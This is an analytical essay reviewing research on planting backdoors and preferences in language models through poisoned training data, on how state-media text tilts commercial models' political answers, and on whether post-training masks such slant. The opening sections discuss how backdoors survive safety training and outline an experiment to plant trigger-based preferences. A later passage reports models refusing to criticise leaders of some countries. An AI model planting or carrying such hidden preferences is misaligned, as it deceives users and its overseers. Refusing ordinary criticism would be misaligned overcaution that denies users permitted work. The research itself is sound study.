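Two results suggest that variety in the documents doesn't fully explain whether a planted behaviour survives. The base models in Graf and colleagues' experiment favoured the chosen company on questions they had never seen, so they had learned more than the wording. Hu and colleagues' documents demonstrating the behaviour also covered a wide range of topics and styles, yet post-training removed most of that backdoor. Stating the rule may have mattered more than varying the documents. The older results of Zhang and colleagues are hard to explain with either idea, because their planted preferences came from demonstrations and still survived SFT and DPO in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

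The different trends might come from the measures themselves. A model only had to assign a higher probability to one prepared sentence than to another to show a preference, which even a 65-million-parameter model can do. An attack counted only if the agent wrote a usable command in reply to an unfamiliar request. Larger models are better at writing commands of any kind, so the success rate could rise with size even if the planted association were no stronger.

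The amount of training text, either in total or per parameter, also varied with model size. Graf and colleagues kept the ratio at about 40 tokens per parameter, so their larger models were trained on more poison as well as more clean text. Hu and colleagues trained every model in their main experiment on the same corpus, which works out to about 167 tokens per parameter for the smallest and 25 for the largest. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that larger models trained on fewer tokens are easier to fine-tune, so the ratio may affect how post-training changes a model.

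A few extra runs by Hu and colleagues suggest that a planted behaviour does survive later fine-tuning and safety training. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on a smaller corpus of 40 billion tokens, with 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, and it scored 20.8% on Pass@32. Models of the same size averaged 4.0% in the main experiment, with ten times as many poisoned documents. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the full corpus with 50,000 poisoned documents scored only 0.8%, so the smaller model kept far more of the backdoor. With only one run on each side, the difference may be due to chance, but it casts some doubt on the rule that backdoor success grows with model size.

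Research on ordinary forgetting also gives mixed results on whether larger models forget less. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) found that small models could lose up to 80% of their pretraining progress, while larger ones kept more. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) also found less forgetting in larger models during instruction tuning, a form of SFT. But *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that larger models forgot more. *CapTrack* (2026) found no consistent relationship between model size and forgetting for most abilities, and concluded that forgetting depends on how the training method, the data and the ability interact.

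Results from backdoor studies are equally mixed. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), up to 91% of one simple backdoor remained after clean fine-tuning in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, but only 4% in one with 1.5 billion. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) found that larger models usually learned poisoned behaviour faster during fine-tuning, although one family of models seemed to show the reverse. The speed at which a model learns a behaviour does not establish how well it will retain it.

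Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable as their own, because poisoning success was still rising with model size at 4 billion parameters. Their concern is reasonable, but it is a weak prediction because many other factors change with size. They acknowledge that they could not afford to test it, and that nobody knows how well poisoning would work in a pipeline with a midtraining phase like Olmo 3's.

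### An experiment that would decide

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to plant the same behaviour in different ways. The behaviour could be a preference for one of two invented carmakers. In half the models the preference would always apply, and in the other half it would apply only when a trigger was present. Half of each group would learn it from a few repeated examples and half from many varied statements, with the same total amount of poisoned data. Every model would get the same number of clean tokens per parameter and the same post-training. The researchers would then measure the probability each model assigned to prepared sentences and the choices it made in free-form answers.

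If the permanent preference faded as models got larger and the triggered one did not, regardless of how the models had learned them, clean data would be the likely cause. If behaviour learned from varied statements survived in large models with or without a trigger, the teaching method would matter more. If the trend depended on which test the researchers used, much of the apparent conflict would come from differences between the tests.

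This experiment would require 36 models, with three model sizes and three runs of each version. Based on the training times Hu and colleagues report, pretraining them would take at most about 1,400 days on a single Nvidia H200 processor, or about three weeks on 64 of them. The result would also be relevant beyond deliberate attacks, because an untriggered preference resembles the political slant that models absorb without anyone planting it.

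It would matter to Kestria because the allegiance Kestria wants shares a feature with each of the planted behaviours. Users would type the country's name themselves, as they would the ordinary trigger, but a developer's examples of balanced answers would discourage the model from favouring Kestria, just as they would discourage it from favouring a carmaker.

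## Has state-controlled media already tilted commercial models?

Kestria is invented, but many real governments decide what their countries' newspapers and broadcasters publish, and much of that output ends up on the web, where crawlers can copy it. In China, the Communist Party's Publicity Department scripts some news articles itself. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues investigated whether such text has already made commercial models more favourable to the governments behind it. They use "state-coordinated media" to mean news text that a government has scripted or selected.

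The route they propose requires no plan to influence AI. A government controls its press to influence its own citizens, the press supplies much of the text in the national language, and developers train models on that text. In the UC San Diego press release *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web They*, co-author Margaret Roberts says the findings are not evidence that governments control media with chatbots in mind, or that AI companies set out to please them. Russia's Pravda network differs because researchers suspect it of seeding text deliberately. If this account is right, the models have acquired a slant but not a secret loyalty, because nobody put it there on purpose.

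Developers of commercial models do not disclose their training data, so Waight and colleagues ran six studies, each covering part of the path from state-controlled media to model output. They concede in *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, a Good Authority essay for general readers, that none of the six could prove the claim alone.

### State text in the training data

The first study searched CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus that combines five earlier collections of crawled web text and contains 189.5 million documents in Chinese. The researchers compared these with two sets of state-coordinated articles. One consisted of scripted news and the other came from Xuexi Qiangguo, the party's official study app. As in deduplication, they measured how many short overlapping sequences two documents shared, here sequences of five words. If no sequence repeats within a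 document, their measure is

$$\cos(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{\sqrt{|A|\,|B|}}$$

where A and B are the two documents' sets of sequences. They counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. Two articles of equal length reach that score when they share a fifth of their sequences, so a match can be a partial copy or a page that quotes official text at length, including one that quotes it to criticise it.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the corpus. The rate was much higher among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a page on the team's companion website, reports a peak of 24% for terms connected with the party's plenums, the full meetings of its Central Committee. Official prose therefore makes up a much larger share of a model's training data on Chinese politics than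 of its Chinese data overall.

UC San Diego reports that only about 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news domains. The rest had spread to other websites, so a developer who blocked every known government and news site would still keep nearly nine in ten of the matching documents.

The researchers also point out that the matching documents were about 41 times as common as pages from Chinese Wikipedia. The comparison is slightly unfair, since it counts copies of state text on any site but Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own site. But counting both by website gives the same ratio, because pages from government and court domains make up 1.65% of the Chinese documents whose addresses are known, though most of those pages are presumably not news.

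Because OpenAI and Anthropic don't use CulturaX as their corpus, the researchers tested whether commercial models had been trained on similar text. They selected 1,000 phrases that were highly distinctive of state-coordinated media and 1,000 from general Chinese web text, gave each model the first half of each phrase, and compared its continuation with the real ending. GPT-3.5 Instruct, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet completed between 3% and 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the general phrases.

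They used a generous threshold for counting a phrase as completed, accepting any edit distance below 0.4. Edit distance here is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, relative to its length. Official Chinese is also formulaic, so a model that had absorbed the style might complete a slogan it had never read, though it would still have had to learn the style from its training data. The test is decent evidence that the models had trained on state-coordinated text or on pages repeating it, but it does not show that the text affected the models' output about politics.

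When the team repeated the test on ten newer models for the website, recitation rates were higher. Larger models tend to memorise more, but the method had also changed. *Memorization Evidence* explains that the newer models could write up to 256 tokens instead of 64 and were told to continue the text without comment. The scoring also now counted the ending anywhere in the answer, so a longer answer had more chances to match. Comparing state phrases with general ones in the same model avoids this problem, and the models still completed the state phrases more often.

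### Adding state text to a model

In the only study that changed a model's training, Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, an older open model from Meta, and continued its pretraining on Chinese documents. They chose it because its original training data contained hardly any Chinese state media, according to *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, a *Fortune* news article (Osmonbekov, 2026). They then asked the trained model about Chinese leaders, institutions and politics, and put the same questions to a copy that was instruction fine-tuned but not trained on the extra documents. A judge picked the answer more favourable to the government. If the extra documents had no effect, the judge would pick the trained model's answer half the time.

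After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model won nearly 80% of the comparisons when the questions were in Chinese. After 64,000, some answers had reversed. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the unmodified model replied that it is, while the trained one replied that China is a democracy whose socialist system reflects "people's democracy". Most differences may have been smaller, since a slightly warmer answer also counts as a win.

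The researchers repeated the training with unscripted news from state-controlled outlets, and again with general Chinese web text from CulturaX. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* reports that all three corpora made the model more favourable. Scripted articles had the largest effect and general web text the smallest.

The general web text may have had an effect because it contains state media. At the average rate, about 105 documents in a sample of 6,400 would match state media. Alternatively, ordinary Chinese writing may be more favorable to China's government than the mostly English text Meta used to train Llama 2, or practice in Chinese may have produced fuller answers that the judge mistook for warmer ones. In each case, comparing the model trained on scripted articles with the unmodified model overstates the effect of the scripting. Comparing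 it with the models trained on the other two corpora is fairer, and still shows a difference, but a smaller one.

The experiment also gave state media advantages it lacks in a normal training run. The scripted corpus contained only state-scripted documents, and the researchers trained the model on all of them at the very end of pretraining. In their essay for Good Authority, they advise caution about the result because recently added documents influence a model more. Tice and colleagues found the same effect with their documents about AI behaviour. The experiment shows that scripted news can change a model's political answers, but it doesn't measure how much of a commercial model's slant comes from a few million such documents scattered through trillions of tokens.

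The added text affected answers in Chinese more than those in English. Among other languages, answers changed most in those with writing systems similar to Chinese, such as Japanese, probably because they share tokens with Chinese. The researchers could therefore test closed models by comparing languages. If a commercial model had been trained on Chinese state media, its answers should be more favorable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English.

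### The language gap in commercial models

Waight and colleagues asked four commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and English, and had another model judge which answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions. It picked the Chinese answer 68.8% of the time for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus.

GPT-4o had judged the GPT models' answers, including its own, and Opus had judged the Claude models' answers. In a separate study, nine people compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers without knowing which language each had come from. They rated the Chinese answer as more favourable in 75.3% of pairs about China. For questions not about China, their choices were no different from chance, so GPT-3.5's answers were not simply more favourable in Chinese on every topic. The gap also appeared with questions that real people had typed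 into a chatbot or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

By the time *Nature* published the article, companies had retired most of these models. The team therefore repeated the comparison on nine newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The new comparison, described in *Model Audit*, used 828 questions about leaders, countries and institutions in six nations, and a panel of six models judged the answers. All nine models were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English.

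DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, had the smallest gap, with its Chinese answers scoring only 59%. Its English answers already praised China's "whole-process people's democracy", so the Chinese ones could not be much more favourable. A model whose answers completely favoured Beijing in every language would score 50%, as would a perfectly neutral one.

To compare the models directly, the team had judges choose between different models' answers in the same language, then combined these results with the language comparisons using the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each model-and-language pair i a strength θ_i, such that

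$$P(i\text{ more favourable than }j)=\frac{\theta_i}{\theta_i+\theta_j}$$

In *Cross-Model Audit*, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages. A judge would pick its answer over an average entry's as the more favourable about 98% of the time (odds of about 40 to 1). DeepSeek has to follow official Chinese rules on training corpora, so its slant may have causes other than the unplanned absorption of state media.

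The language gap also depends on the English answers. A post on the blog flyingpenguin objected that the criteria Waight and colleagues apply to Chinese propaganda fit American national narratives in English text just as well. This doesn't refute the finding, but the English answers are only a point of comparison. If English sources are too harsh on China, a model could show a large gap even if its Chinese answers were fair.

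The newer results are not an exact replication, because the team dropped every question that a model had refused in either language. The original study included refusals in the judging, and they usually lost. Dropping them removed about 24% of the questions for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. This keeps refusals from being counted as unfavourable answers, but it may also remove the questions on which political restrictions matter most.

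### From China to 37 countries

If state control of the press causes the gap, the gap should appear in other countries too. For the last study, the researchers chose 37 countries where at least 70% of the main language's speakers live in the country, so that its government could plausibly influence much of the text in that language. They asked the same four models 6,051 questions in English and in the national languages, and compared the results with each country's score on the World Press Freedom Index.

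The less free a country's press, the more often the answer in its own language was the one that favoured its government. For countries with a free press, the language made little difference, though answers about a few governments were slightly less favourable in the country's own language. GPT-5.5 later produced the same pattern. In its results for the newer models, *Cross-National Audit* again excludes refusals, which ranged from 2.5% of questions for GPT-5.5 to 33.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

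This study shows that the gap is not unique to China and that models do not automatically describe a country more favorably in its own language. But the study stresses that this is a correlation across 37 countries. Countries with little press freedom differ from the others in many ways, including wealth, how much text their citizens post online and how much effort AI companies put into their languages.

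### What else could explain the gap?

People who write in Chinese may think better of China's government than people who write in English do, and a model would then learn to favour it even from uncensored text. The neutral result for questions about other subjects doesn't exclude this, since national pride would also affect only the answers about China. The 37-country study is better evidence against it, because it found little sign of such pride in languages spoken in countries with a free press. Even so, a controlled press helps form the opinions that citizens post online, so popular sentiment partly reflects state influence.

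Governments also shape the web by removing text. In a country where criticising the president is a crime, a corpus will contain little criticism of the president even if it includes no state articles. The Llama experiment added favourable text and did not test the effect of missing criticism. Filtering out state articles should help if they cause the slant, but developers have no text to replace the criticism that citizens dared not write.

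The judges in the newer audit read machine translations, which could distort the comparison. The team had the Chinese answers translated into English and the English answers into Chinese, so translation could explain the result only if it favoured the same side in both directions. The AI judges could also be wrong, but on GPT-3.5 their overall result was close to the human raters' (72.6% against 75.3%, though not necessarily on the same questions). Human raters checked no other model, so the figures for newer systems depend on AI judges alone.

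Uneven post-training is harder to dismiss. Developers probably write more examples of balanced political answers in English than in Khmer or Chinese. Pretraining could give a model the same slant in every language, and post-training could correct it mainly in English. The pretraining text would still be the source of the slant, but the size of the gap would also reflect the uneven correction. Weak post-training cannot be the whole explanation, because some languages of countries with a free press presumably also receive little of it and show hardly any gap.

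Models may also have learned which governments are risky to criticise. Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's decisions, asked ten commercial models to write political criticism of leaders in ten countries. Osmonbekov reports that the models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about freer countries, even though the testers were in Australia. When Gemini 3 Pro declined to criticise the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, its reasoning nearly always cited criminal restrictions or laws against insulting the monarch. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused no requests. A developer's caution about the law could produce such refusals without any state media in the training data, and might also soften the answers a model does give.

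A cleaner test would be to train two multilingual models on the same realistic corpus, but with state-coordinated text removed for one, and then give both the same post-training. If the language gap were smaller in the model trained without that text, the text would be a cause of the gap, and the difference between the models would show how much it contributed. None of the six studies did this. They make a good case that state-coordinated text is in the training data and can tilt a model in the observed direction, but they don't measure how much of the tilt in commercial models it causes.

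### Why small languages are most exposed

Chinese has an enormous amount of other text to dilute official news. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) measured how much state media appears in other languages. A search of FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open corpora built from Common Crawl, found 118 million articles in 114 languages from outlets listed in the State Media Monitor database. The database includes public broadcasters such as the BBC as well as outlets like Russia's RT, and rates how much control the government has over each.

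The table shows some of the languages with the highest shares. Multiplying the first two columns gives the third.

| Language | Share of web pages from state media | Of those, share from government-controlled outlets | Controlled outlets' share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
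| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |

Li and colleagues found that state media made up 8.3% of the pages in Turkmen, but only 1.0% in Russian and 0.2% in Chinese. Their Chinese figure is much lower than the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found in CulturaX because they counted only pages on the outlets' own websites, while Waight and colleagues counted copied text anywhere. Matching documents from known government or news domains made up about 0.2% of CulturaX's Chinese documents, close to Li and colleagues' figure. The totals for other languages may also be too low, though nobody has measured how widely state articles in Khmer or Turkmen are copied.

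The database covers outlets of every state, so a high share does not necessarily mean that one government dominates. Since 2025 it has classed the US government's foreign broadcasters as state-controlled. One of these, Radio Free Asia, has published in Uyghur and often criticises Beijing, so some of the 10.4% may contradict China's official line. Another, Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, publishes in Belarusian and Turkmen.

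Small languages are still the most exposed, because other writers produce so little text in them and much of it is poor. When documents disagree, a model tends to learn how often each claim appears. A ministry that publishes a thousand articles a year barely changes those frequencies in English, but it may supply a large part of the political writing in a language with a few million speakers. Its articles are also professionally edited and have no paywall, so developers have a strong reason to use them when usable text is scarce. If only Kestrians spoke Kestrian, their government might tilt a model's answers in that language just by running its news agency as usual.

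Independent publishers can have a similar effect, even in English, when they block web crawlers. State media of all kinds made up 0.19% of FineWeb's English pages in 2025, but controlled outlets' share of state-media pages had risen from 39% in 2013 to 93%. (Under the database's 2022 ratings, which predate the change for US broadcasters, it rose from 33% to 82%.) Part of the increase dates from 2016, when the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled. The sharpest rise began in late 2024, and Li and colleagues attribute it to publishers blocking crawlers. The number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold, while controlled outlets mostly remained open to crawlers.

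## Does post-training override political slant from pretraining, or only mask it?

A developer whose corpus contains a lot of state media can try to correct the model in post-training. Post-training might teach an assistant to present both sides of the border war and answer every question about Kestria and Dolmark evenly. Those even answers could mean that the slant is gone, or that the assistant has learned to handle questions that look political while the slant still affects the rest of what it writes. Researchers also disagree about how much political slant comes from pretraining.

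### Telling override from masking

Suppose a developer trains two base models that differ only in their corpora. Model A's corpus has ten times as much Kestrian text as Dolmarkian, and model B's has the reverse. Before post-training, they score +6 and −6 on a scale from −10 (always favours Dolmark) to +10 (always favours Kestria). The developer gives both models the same post-training and then tests them in four ways. Direct questions in English ask who was to blame for the war. Indirect tasks, such as ranking bids from suppliers in the two countries, never mention politics but affect both countries' interests. The developer also asks the direct questions in Kestrian, and asks them again in English after a little further training on irrelevant text, such as recipes. The table gives invented scores for three possible outcomes, with model A's score first.

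| Test after post-training | Slant overridden | Slant masked | Slant persists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions in English | +1 / +1 | +1 / +1 | +6 / −4 |
| Indirect tasks | +1 / +1 | +5 / −4 | +6 / −5 |
| Direct questions in Kestrian | +1 / +1 | +4 / −2 | +7 / −3 |
| Direct questions after further training | +1 / +1 | +3 / −2 | +5 / −4 |

If post-training has overridden the slant, the models agree on every test, though their scores need not be zero. Here both score +1, so post-training has introduced a slight tilt of its own, but nobody could tell from the answers which corpus either model was trained on. If post-training has only masked the slant, the models agree on direct questions but disagree on at least one other test. If the slant persists, they disagree even on direct questions.

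Most published studies make an easier comparison, between a base model and its post-trained version. This shows how far post-training moved the model, but not whether the corpus's influence survived. For example, post-training might move model A from +6 to +8 and model B from −6 to −4. Both would have shifted two points towards Kestria, but the 12-point gap between them would remain.

A fuller version of the test also uses two sets of post-training data, which makes four finished models. If $s_{A1}$ is model A's score after post-training on dataset 1, and so on, the average effects of pretraining and post-training are

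$$E_{\text{pre}}=\frac{(s_{A1}-s_{B1})+(s_{A2}-s_{B2})}{2},\qquad E_{\text{post}}=\frac{(s_{A1}-s_{A2})+(s_{B1}-s_{B2})}{2}$$

Tice and colleagues pretrained base models on corpora that differed in their text about AI behaviour, then gave the models identical post-training, and a large difference between them persisted. None of the studies of political slant described below ran this experiment with political text, presumably because training base models from scratch is expensive.

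### Political text in the training data

For several years, most researchers assumed that a model inherits its political slant from its corpus. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng and colleagues, 2023) supported this view by tracing models' political leanings to the politics of their training text. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) has since measured the political content of both the text and the models' answers.

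Researchers sampled between 145,000 and 474,000 documents from each of six datasets and used language models to label each document's political leaning. About 5% of the documents in the pretraining datasets leaned left or right, and among those, left-leaning documents were 1.7 to 2.6 times as common as right-leaning ones. Olmo 3's post-training data contained less political content, but its left-to-right ratio was higher, at 6.3 for the SFT data and 4.5 for the DPO data.

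The researchers then chose eight policies, such as expanding the welfare state or restricting migration. They scored each dataset's stance on each policy as (S − O)/(S + O), where S and O are the numbers of documents that support and oppose the policy. To measure the models' stances, they gave each model 72 versions of each of 239 statements from European voting-advice websites and sampled 30 answers to every version.

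The stances of the models and the data were closely correlated. For Olmo 3, the correlation was 0.92 between the base model and its main pretraining corpus, 0.96 between the model after SFT and the SFT data, and 0.93 after DPO. It was 0.88 for Falcon 2's base model and 0.66 for Pythia, the only correlation that was not statistically significant. Ceron and colleagues conclude that the match between data and model already exists after pretraining.

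The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't establish that pretraining caused the slant. All six datasets leaned the same way on all eight policies, and the stances of the pretraining datasets had an average pairwise correlation of 0.96. A model's stances would therefore match those of a corpus it wasn't trained on almost as well as those of its own. The experiment is like running the Kestrian test with two corpora that both favour Kestria.

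The correlation also ignores how strong a slant is. With d_i for the data's stance on policy i and m_i for the model's, it is

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (d_i-\bar d)(m_i-\bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (d_i-\bar d)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)^2}}$$

where the bars mark averages. Dividing every m_i by ten leaves r unchanged. A base model with barely detectable opinions can thus score as high as an assistant with firm ones, provided that it leans the same way on the same policies. Olmo 3's base model did lean more weakly than the finished versions, and on two of the eight policies it had no statistically significant stance.

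### The case for post-training

Studies that measure the size of a political slant usually find most of it in post-trained models. In *Only a Little to the Left* (2025), Faulborn, Sen and colleagues gave 11 models 89 political statements, wording each prompt in 30 ways. They scored how much more often a model agreed with right-leaning statements than with left-leaning ones. The base models of Falcon, Llama 2 and Mistral all scored close to zero, while the post-trained versions leaned left. GPT-3.5 was clearly on the left but GPT-4 was close to the centre, so post-training evidently doesn't have to produce a strong slant.

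*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) places models on the same scale as American voters. The scale is the single dimension that best explained the differences between respondents on 46 policy questions from a 2022 survey of 60,000 people. Self-described strong Democrats averaged −3.06 and strong Republicans about +4.2.

Before post-training, the three models' scores differed by up to about 2.4 points, with Llama 3.1 70B left of centre at −1.73 and the other two near the centre. After post-training, all three scored around −2.75. Qwen 2.5 moved 3.4 points to the left, Falcon 3 moved 2.9 and Llama moved 1.0. The shift was similar on questions from the 2024 survey. The researchers conclude that the slant does not mainly come from pretraining data.

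The three models converged on direct questions, as they would if post-training had overridden their differences or only masked them. But their developers used different post-training data, and the study did not compare the base and finished models on indirect tasks.

Bladon and Bent (2026) make a similar argument about countries in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*. They wrote 79 short scenarios about a conflict between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and filled in the names from 28 pairs of real countries. A model had to choose which country had acted more justifiably and, separately, which had acted less justifiably. The main results use the 31 scenarios where the answers to these two questions were usually consistent.

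The researchers tested seven base models and their post-trained versions, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They measured the log-odds that a model would choose China over the other country, so zero is neutral and +2.91 means odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. These are the results in English for the four Chinese models.

| Model | Developer | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
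| Qwen 2.5 | Alibaba | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| Baichuan 2 | Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| GLM 4 | Zhipu | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Yi 1.5 | 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 |

Three of the four Chinese models moved towards China, and all three Western models moved away from it. With only seven models, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance one time in eight. Qwen was also the only model that ended up clearly favouring China, so the result is better evidence about Alibaba than about Chinese developers in general.

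However, Qwen's preference was more than a superficial addition to a neutral model. When told to answer as neutrally as possible, Qwen kept about half of its preference. When invented countries replaced the real ones, it most favoured Zhaodong, whose name sounds Chinese, and least favoured Bretherland, whose name sounds English. Post-training can evidently create a slant that extends to situations its examples probably didn't cover.

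### Surveying a model that doesn't answer questions

A base model continues text, so a survey question may get an answer, another question or a list of every option. The studies that find neutral base models could therefore be measuring confusion. Suppose a base model responds to the content of a question in a share c of cases and otherwise answers at random. If its slant when it does respond is s, a survey will measure about

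$$\text{measured slant}\approx c\times s$$

With c at 0.2, a slant of −0.5 is measured as −0.1. If post-training raises c to 0.95 without changing the slant, the measured value becomes −0.48, and post-training appears to have created most of the slant.

Faulborn and colleagues' results show clear signs of this problem. Depending on how they worded the request, the base version of Llama 2 7B could appear moderately left-wing or strongly right-wing, so a score near zero may be an average of contradictory readings. They also discarded about a third of all answers because their classifier could not interpret them confidently. Pythia, the model with the weakest correlation in Ceron and colleagues' study, also gave many invalid answers.

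Answers in the right format aren't necessarily meaningful. Aldahoul and colleagues excluded the base version of Mistral Nemo because it answered "Support" to every question when that option came first and "Oppose" to every question when the order was reversed. Bladon and Bent found that Qwen's base model put 99.8% of its probability on the two permitted letters, and they regard this as evidence that their test could have detected a preference. But a model that always picked the letter A would pass the same check, and it would score exactly zero because they averaged the results over both orders of the countries. Bladon and Bent concede that base models may have preferences the test doesn't bring out.

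Confusion explains the voter study's results less well. For the three base models that Aldahoul and colleagues kept, the most common answer to more than 85% of the questions was the same whichever option came first. These answers included roughly as many conservative positions as liberal ones, while the post-trained versions were about as politically consistent as strongly partisan voters. Post-training therefore seems to have changed these models' stated opinions, not just made existing opinions easier to measure.

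Base models are also less clearly distinct from post-trained models than these comparisons assume. Bladon and Bent suspect that GLM's published base model had already trained on instruction data, because it behaved unlike the other six base models. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) notes that Alibaba used its earlier post-trained Qwen models to filter Qwen 2.5's pretraining data and write some of it. Text shaped by one model's post-training can become part of the next model's pretraining data.

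### Swapping the post-training data

The closest experiment so far to the Kestrian test concerns errors of reasoning instead of politics. *Instructed to Bias*, a 2023 paper, found that post-trained models show some of the same irrational habits as people, but left open which stage of training produced them. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of the two datasets that the models' developers had used for instruction tuning. They repeated each combination three times with different random seeds and tested the resulting models for 32 cognitive biases.

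If the instruction data determined the biases, models that shared a dataset should have resembled one another. If pretraining determined them, models with the same base should have. The researchers compared the two groupings with a silhouette score:

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

For each model, a is its average distance from the others in its group and b is its average distance from the other group. A score of 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and 0 means the grouping explains nothing. Grouping the models by base model scored 0.104, by instruction data 0.028, and at random 0.014. Llama 2 and Mistral models that other people had fine-tuned showed the same pattern.

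Pretraining had more influence than the instruction data, but 0.104 is a low score, so most of the variation did not closely follow either grouping. The two base models also differed in size, architecture and corpus, and any of these differences could explain why models tuned from the same base resembled one another.

The most useful result for the political dispute concerns belief bias, the habit of judging an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable. On one measure, the two base models scored almost the same, 0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5. After their original instruction tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored +0.50. When the researchers swapped the instruction-tuning datasets, most of the OLMo models still scored below zero and most of the T5 models above it. Something the models had acquired before post-training determined which way instruction tuning shifted their scores,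 although the test had shown almost no difference between the base models.

A neutral base model is therefore weak evidence that pretraining did not contribute to a slant. Two base models could give equally neutral answers about Kestria and still respond to the same post-training in opposite ways. Whether political slant works like this is unknown. Developers deliberately train assistants on how to answer political questions, and they probably give much less attention to belief bias.

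Some evidence from models' internal activity also suggests that post-training can strengthen an existing tendency. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy* examined this activity while cues such as a user's suggested answer were influencing the models. It reports that a pattern associated with the resulting biases was faint in the base models, and that alignment tuning made it three to five times stronger. But most of the biases were barely detectable in the base models, so post-training may have created those almost from nothing.

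### Indirect tests

Social prejudice offers better evidence of masking, because researchers have long tested for it indirectly. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) gave people and models descriptions of invented individuals that varied in traits such as gender, religion and occupation. In one task, the respondent played a landlord deciding whether to invite an applicant to view a flat. On a five-point scale, people rated trans women 0.21 points lower than men. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B rated them 0.18 lower, but the post-trained version rated them 0.05 higher.

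Post-training seemed to reverse the prejudice when models were asked to judge people, but not when they completed sentences from Wikipedia. In the completion test, every model wrote more toxic text about African Americans than about European Americans, although the difference was smaller after post-training. Weeber and colleagues suspect that explicit words such as "trans" prompt the approving answers that models learn in post-training.

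The results of their other indirect test are less consistent. It asks questions with too little information to answer, such as which of two people did something, and measures how often a model picks the stereotypical person instead of saying that it can't tell. According to the paper's text, instruction tuning reduced this bias. But in its figures for these questions, the bias score fell in two Qwen models (from 12.0 to 4.3 and from 10.9 to 3.7), stayed at 6.1 in Llama 70B, and rose in Llama 8B (from 2.3 to 8.6) and Mistral 7B (from 2.2 to 11.9). The base versions of Llama 8B and Mistral 7B may again have scored low because they answered randomly.

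Earlier work that Weeber and colleagues summarise fits masking better than overriding. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that models showed little prejudice when a prompt stated someone's race, but a good deal when the person's dialect implied it, especially after training on human feedback. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that additional preference training reduced explicit bias but not implicit bias. Similarly, a model with a preference for Kestria could learn to answer every question about the war impartially but still favour job applicants with Kestrian surnames.

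*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2026) traced a similar distinction through every stage of Olmo 3's training, using arbitrary choices with no political content. After SFT, the model named the monarch all 30 times it was asked to choose a random popular butterfly. It still usually chose the monarch when the researchers disguised the question, for example by asking which butterfly to put on a birthday invitation. They called a bias deep if the answer persisted across 30 such disguised questions and shallow if it did not.

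The base model had a deep bias on 9.8% of 4,442 questions, compared with 10.8% after SFT and 12.6% at the end of post-training. Shallow biases, which depend on how the question is worded, rose much more, from 8.0% to 25.0% and then 38.9%. So post-training mostly added shallow biases. But not all the deep biases were inherited, since even among the very deepest after SFT, only 62% had the same favourite answer as the base model.

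Vo and colleagues also report that deep biases are harder to remove, because further fine-tuning for diversity reduced them by 4.5 percentage points and shallow ones by 10.3. But deep biases were less common to begin with, and if the rates started at the 10.8% and 25.0% measured after SFT, both kinds fell by about two fifths. A second method, which changed only the prompt, reduced deep biases by 1.6 points and shallow ones by 5.8. From the same starting rates, that is a smaller proportional drop for deep biases.

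### Drifting back towards pretraining

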